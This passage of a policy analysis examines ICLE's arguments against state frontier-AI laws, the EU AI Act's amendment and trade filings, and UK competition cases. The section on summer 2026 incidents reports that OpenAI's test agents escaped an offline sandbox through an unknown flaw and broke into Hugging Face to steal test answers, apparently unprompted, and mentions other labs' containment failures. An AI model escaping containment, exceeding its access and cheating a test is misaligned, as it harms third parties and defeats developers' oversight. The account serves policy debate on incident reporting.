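ICLE's broadest claim against the frontier laws is that protocols, disclosures and audits have "little correlation to safety". None of the 59 footnotes in its October 2025 comments supports this claim. Testing it would require comparing the safety records of developers that follow such procedures with those of developers that don't, which would be hard because there are few frontier developers and California's law took effect only in January 2026.

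Much of the rest of the document is hard to reconcile with the claim. ICLE praises a space law that made operators disclose risks and safety records. It suggests that the Food and Drug Administration approve a manufacturer's testing and monitoring system for medical AI, so that the product can keep improving without a new review each time. It also wants agencies to promise not to penalize firms that follow specified testing and monitoring practices. These positions make sense only if protocols and disclosures have some connection to safety.

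A more modest version of the claim is plausible. Companies can produce paperwork without changing what they do, and some safety advocates share this worry. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) complains that California's law would let a company announce that it does essentially nothing about a risk, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. Both the group and ICLE put little trust in unverified promises, but they disagree about whether an auditor can make them more reliable. The group wants minimum standards and outside checks, while ICLE wants states to leave model development alone.

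### The state laws

California first tried a stricter approach with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and held them liable if they failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics warned that the bill's threshold could become obsolete, covering routine models but missing smaller ones with dangerous abilities. ICLE makes the same general point about badly targeted rules, but it has no known position on the bill itself. Partly because of the controversy, later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability.

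According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2025), Newsom signed the successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the state will publish only anonymized annual summaries, so officials will have more evidence than outside researchers will.

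The record of SB 53 also contains evidence of advocacy groups' influence, of a kind that is missing for ICLE. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists Economic Security California Action and Encode among the bill's sources, the legislature's term for those who proposed it. ICLE's October comments, sent a month after Newsom signed the bill, discuss three other California AI laws but not SB 53.

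ICLE objected to New York's RAISE Act because it reaches models built in other states. That objection concerns New York's jurisdiction more than the act's safety requirements. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53 by requiring reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December.

Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. ICLE isn't known to have commented on SB 315, but its remark about audits applies to the law.

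Arnold and Llerena note that the California, New York and Illinois laws define a reportable incident identically. This weakens the argument that companies face a patchwork of state laws, at least on this point.

Some scholars with free-market sympathies accept the basic approach. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. ICLE makes the same observation about speed but recommends waiting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that works mainly on security, describes signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

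### The incidents of summer 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment without internet access and with some safeguards switched off. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without being told to. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had announced serious containment failures of their own, according to LawAI.

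Probably none of the three state laws would cover the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. Even if a report had been mandatory, it would have needed little more than the date and a short summary.

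Someone who shares ICLE's doubts could point out that the disclosure laws arguably missed a major incident, which the companies then disclosed voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws are too narrow. They want companies to report such events, including those involving unreleased models, before anyone is hurt, and they want agencies to have the power to investigate. Their conclusion seems better because, when they wrote, OpenAI's voluntary account left out much of what an outsider would need to judge the danger, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and how quickly the company noticed.

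Existing law offers some recourse here. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents, Axios reported, which may lead to action under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. ICLE thinks the system should work roughly this way. But computer-crime laws generally require intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count when no person ordered the break-in. Hugging Face could sue for its losses, but a lawsuit over one incident would probably not uncover similar failures at other companies.

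A web search found no response to the incidents from ICLE or on Truth on the Market, though it may have missed one. A response would need to address the 2004 space law, which ICLE cites as a precedent, because that law allowed the FAA to regulate after a serious incident.

Events seem to have influenced officials more than either side's papers did. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in the Trump administration's statements to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said in Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in might not lead to regulation by itself, but that US regulators had now had several "wake-up moments".

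### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

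ICLE dismissed audits in 2025, but they are now part of the policy of an administration whose campaign against state AI laws ICLE supports. The Accord is voluntary, so it is compatible with strategic forbearance. But if audits correlate little with safety, voluntary audits are a waste of money too. The companies' agreement is only weak evidence that audits work, since the companies may also have wanted to please the White House or avoid a law.

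The same search found no ICLE response to the Accord. Cato, an ICLE ally, has commented on a similar document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House released with leading AI companies. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

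Libertarians can welcome measures in a voluntary agreement that they would oppose in a statute. Safety advocates consider such agreements weak because they are voluntary. In a comment that LawAI published about an August event on the incidents, Arnold said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". Illinois's mandatory audits don't begin until 2028, and Congress could override the requirement before then.

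## ICLE in the European Union and United Kingdom debates

Unlike the US Congress, the European Union has passed a single AI law for its whole market. The AI Act, published in July 2024, sorts AI systems by risk, according to *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the European Parliament's research service. The law bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software, requires transparency for some others and leaves the rest alone. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, check their training data and allow for human oversight. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules that depend on their capabilities.

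Because this law applies in all 27 member states, ICLE objects to its content rather than to a patchwork of rules. It raised its objections in consultations by the European Commission, the EU's executive. It also asked the US Trade Representative (USTR), the office that negotiates trade agreements, to treat the act as a barrier to American exports.

### The Brussels submissions

In September and October 2025 the Commission collected views on a planned "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. ICLE's response was mostly about privacy. In two short paragraphs on the AI Act, ICLE asked for proportionate enforcement, especially toward startups, and careful scrutiny of the guidelines that put the act into practice. ICLE also supported merging the separate reports that a company may have to file about one incident under the AI Act, privacy law and cybersecurity law.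 It did not ask the Commission to postpone any part of the act.

Some of the privacy requests would also affect AI. ICLE wanted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to explicitly require regulators to balance privacy against other interests. It complained that the EU data protection board's opinion on AI models listed many compliance measures without any assurance that a company following them would be safe from penalties. That complaint is fair, because a company can't budget for compliance without knowing what is required. ICLE thought the French privacy regulator's guidance on AI was much better, which supports its view that the main problem is how authorities enforce the GDPR rather than the text.

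The Commission opened a broader review, the Digital Fitness Check, on the day it proposed the Omnibus. ICLE asked the Commission to require a new impact assessment whenever legislators make a substantial late change to a bill, to audit definitions that recur across digital laws, and to keep cumulative costs under permanent review. As an example of a late change, it cited the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators added after ChatGPT appeared and the original assessment did not cover. Safety advocates could accept the proposal for new impact assessments, since late amendments can also weaken a law.

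ICLE again relied on privacy law for evidence of economic harm. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that after the GDPR took effect, monthly venture deals for European technology startups fell 26.1 percent relative to those for American ones. This is better evidence than the projections ICLE used in the preemption debate, because it measures real investment against a comparison group. But it can't show what the AI Act will do, and it doesn't count any benefit to the people whose data the GDPR protects.

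ICLE also argued that data laws could together block uses that none of them forbids alone. It borrowed the legal scholar Michael Heller's idea of an "anti-commons", in which people underuse a resource because too many others can veto its use. A large platform that wants to train a model on its users' data may have to satisfy privacy law, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that restricts how the largest platforms treat rivals and combine data. ICLE cited a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company's dominance may make its users' consent less than voluntary, which leaves platforms less able to rely on consent when they combine data. But in the only ruling on AI training that ICLE described, a court in Cologne tentatively found that Meta could train AI on Facebook and Instagram data without breaking the DMA.

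### The trade filing

USTR publishes an annual report on foreign trade barriers and invites comments beforehand. In its comments for the 2026 edition, ICLE asked USTR to list the AI Act along with several other EU measures. It also set out four aims for negotiations on AI:

- European recognition of safety assessments done to American standards, such as the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology
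- votes for American organizations on the committees that write Europe's technical standards
- a narrower reach, so that the act covers only systems aimed specifically at the EU market
- data rules that specify the result a developer must achieve and leave the method open

The third request has a reasonable basis, because the act can apply to a company outside the EU if someone uses its system's output inside the EU. In ICLE's example, a New York financial firm that runs a risk model for a European client comes under the act even if it never sells the model. But a rule that covered only products marketed in Europe would let a company avoid the act by running its model abroad and sending the results to Europe.

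ICLE adapted its arguments to each audience, describing Booking.com as American or European depending on which suited the argument. In Brussels, it complained that the DMA had hurt European hotels and helped "large American online travel agencies like Booking.com and Expedia". In Washington, arguing that the DMA singles out American firms, it called Booking.com the only European company the law covers. Either label is defensible, since Booking.com has its headquarters in Amsterdam and an American parent.

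ICLE opposed retaliatory tariffs, arguing that American consumers would pay for them, and recommended diplomacy and formal trade disputes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose estimate of privacy costs ICLE has used, was more open to retaliation. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) explains how the United States could open a trade case against the DMA if talks fail.

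ICLE's position was consistent with free-market economics, but ICLE could not control how the administration used a listing. President Trump had held up the 2025 report when he announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, as St. Louis (2026) recalls in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*. Anyone who asked for a new entry that autumn could see that it might help justify a tariff.

### The cost claims

ICLE told USTR that the AI Act, the DMA and the GDPR each impose direct compliance costs on major US technology firms "that exceed $100 million annually". The evidence on the AI Act is an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that has also funded ICLE. CCIA put the cost at $15.2 million a year for an average large provider, so it would take seven such firms to pass $100 million. A reader might take ICLE's figure to mean $100 million for each firm.

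ICLE reaches its total of more than $450 million by counting at least 30 firms, which it doesn't name, at an average of $15.2 million each. At that average, the AI Act would cost five companies $76 million. CCIA's broader estimate of $2.2 billion a year for digital rules in general covers only the five largest US technology companies. On the GDPR, ICLE cites a CCIA total of just over $55 million for the five largest providers, so its GDPR claim also depends on adding more firms.

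The filing also estimates that the AI Act reduces US exports by more than $500 million a year. That figure combines the $450 million with "hundreds of millions" in revenue lost because Apple, Google and Meta launched AI features late in Europe. But compliance spending isn't the same as lost exports, since a company can pay for compliance and keep its customers. The delays are also weak evidence against the AI Act. Apple blamed the DMA when it held back its AI features in 2024, and ICLE's own Fitness Check comments discuss the late arrival of Google's Gemini under the heading of DMA enforcement.

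ICLE's argument about investment conflicts with its argument about the act's reach. ICLE converts a cost of $15.2 million a year into a present value of $152 million, by assuming that the cost lasts forever and discounting at 10 percent, and says that this would discourage a company from opening an AI laboratory in Europe. But if the act applies to systems run from New York or Tokyo when their output is used in the EU, a company with European customers pays the cost wherever it puts the laboratory. The cost is then a reason to avoid the European market rather than a reason to put the laboratory elsewhere.

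The filing's point about small firms is stronger. It cites cost estimates of up to €400,000 per high-risk system, which could exceed what a startup expects to earn in Europe. European startups bear this cost too, so it is better evidence that the act is expensive than that it discriminates against Americans.

### What the EU changed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on November 19, proposed amending the AI Act. Parliament approved an altered version on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The member states' governments approved it on June 29. The table compares the approved version with four of ICLE's requests, two made in Brussels and two in Washington.

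| ICLE's request | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate enforcement, especially for startups | Gives mid-sized firms some of the concessions that small firms already had | Keeps this, where appropriate |
| One report for an incident that falls under several laws | Promises guidance on AI incidents; a separate bill deals with joint reporting | Leaves joint reporting to the separate bill |
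| Data rules based on results | Keeps the rules, but lets more developers use sensitive data to find bias | Similar, with strict safeguards |
| Narrower reach outside the EU | No change | No change |

The first request is the closest match, but it is so general that almost any relief for business would satisfy it. Even in this case, the relief mainly benefits companies that have outgrown the legal definition of a small firm, while ICLE was most concerned about startups.

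The biggest change, which ICLE had not requested in Brussels, was a delay to the high-risk duties. The Commission proposed to tie their start to the availability of technical standards, but the final law sets fixed dates. Duties for systems used in areas such as hiring now begin on December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than originally scheduled, and those for AI inside regulated products begin on August 2, 2028, a year later than scheduled. The delay resembles strategic forbearance in that the EU is waiting for better information, but the duties remain law and have a start date.

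Legislators also made changes that ICLE's submissions on AI don't mention. They exempted machinery from the act's direct application and banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The ban wasn't in the Commission's proposal. The Commission had also declined to prepare an impact assessment for the Omnibus, calling the amendments technical, so the EU amended the AI Act by much the same procedure that ICLE blames for the act's faults.

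### Other explanations for the delay

Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that would supervise and assess high-risk systems. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organizations for the standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026. Without a delay, companies would have had to meet detailed legal requirements before the standards explaining how to comply were finished, which would have been a problem even for a government that wanted strict regulation.

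European politicians and companies had also asked for a delay before ICLE wrote to the Commission. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025. In July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year delay. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote the EU's main report on competitiveness, said in September that the high-risk stage should be delayed. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission and several member states to criticize the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, according to a Bloomberg story cited by PYMNTS.

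ICLE's submission was one of 513 the Commission received in its call for evidence. The proposal's explanatory memorandum describes the responses collectively, and no EU institution is known to have cited ICLE as a reason for changing the AI Act. The submission shows only that ICLE took part. The most important amendment went further than ICLE had asked.

ICLE got the main request in its Washington filing. USTR's new report, released on March 31, 2026, lists the AI Act as a trade barrier, according to St. Louis, who directs trade work at the consumer group Public Citizen. But St. Louis adds that the previous year's report also listed it, and NetChoice (2025), a technology trade association, praised that edition for confronting the act. USTR had therefore adopted the position about seven months before ICLE recommended it.

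Many other groups also took part in the 2026 consultation. CCIA (2026) says it identified 516 digital trade barriers in 61 countries. The National Foreign Trade Council's *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025) devotes about sixteen pages to the EU. USTR also draws on other agencies and American embassies, so it would probably have listed the act again without ICLE.

### Objections from both sides

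St. Louis objects to the trade report as a whole because she thinks it repeats what large companies want and treats ordinary consumer protection as an offense against American business. She believes countries should be free to regulate AI without the threat of tariffs. ICLE also opposes tariffs, which answers part of her objection, but it still wants American officials to bargain over a safety law that Europe's elected legislators passed.

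In November 2025 more than 120 civil-society organizations, including the network European Digital Rights, warned that the wider Omnibus package would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The AI Act required companies that judged their own systems not to be high-risk to register them in a public database. Critics of the AI proposal objected in particular to the Commission's plan to drop this requirement, which would have made it much harder for outsiders to check whether companies were exempting themselves honestly.

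The delay also leaves people with less legal protection. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system in early 2027 can still use discrimination and privacy law, but can't rely on the AI Act's duties to test and document the system. ICLE's cost estimates leave out such losses.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) makes the opposite complaint, calling the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and saying that Brussels mainly bought itself time. Raposo agrees with ICLE that the act overregulates. By that standard, ICLE has won little, since the high-risk requirements it considers too costly are mostly still there.

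### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In 2023, its Conservative government chose to have existing regulators apply general principles to AI. ICLE counts the UK among the countries that rejected the EU's approach in its trade filing. ICLE had less to oppose there, which may be why its known UK submissions concern competition more than safety.

In May 2024 ICLE commented to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. The CMA was deciding whether three deals counted as mergers and, if so, whether they harmed competition. That month the CMA dropped its case on Microsoft and the French developer Mistral because Microsoft had not gained enough influence over Mistral. In September it found that Amazon's investment in Anthropic fell below the legal thresholds for review.

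Only the third case was decided on competition grounds. The CMA found that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, did count as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. All three outcomes suit ICLE, which wants authorities to intervene less. But two were decided on jurisdiction, and the CMA could have learned of Inflection's small market position without ICLE.

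ICLE's comments on Google search concerned the CMA's power under a 2024 act to designate a company as having "strategic market status" and then set rules for its conduct. ICLE criticizes the DMA for imposing duties without a finding of market power. The British law requires such a finding, but it still allows rules before anyone has proved a specific abuse. The CMA designated Google in October 2025. The designation covered the AI-generated summaries in search results but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of the summaries.

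ICLE also commented on the government's 2026 plans to reform the competition regime, which would replace the independent panels that decide major merger cases. Ministers and Parliament, rather than the CMA, make the final decision on these plans. The government had already replaced the CMA's chair in January 2025 with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as part of a drive for growth. There is no known public record of the CMA or the government crediting ICLE with changing a decision.

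ICLE is also not known to have given evidence to Parliament on AI, although committees publish so many written submissions that one could easily go unnoticed. Parliament would have been the natural place to argue about safety legislation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill to create them by the end of 2025.

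On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. ICLE considers similar measures in American frontier laws to be of little use. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that a parliamentary committee had requested a dedicated British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. For now, British developers of frontier models face no domestic statute like California's.
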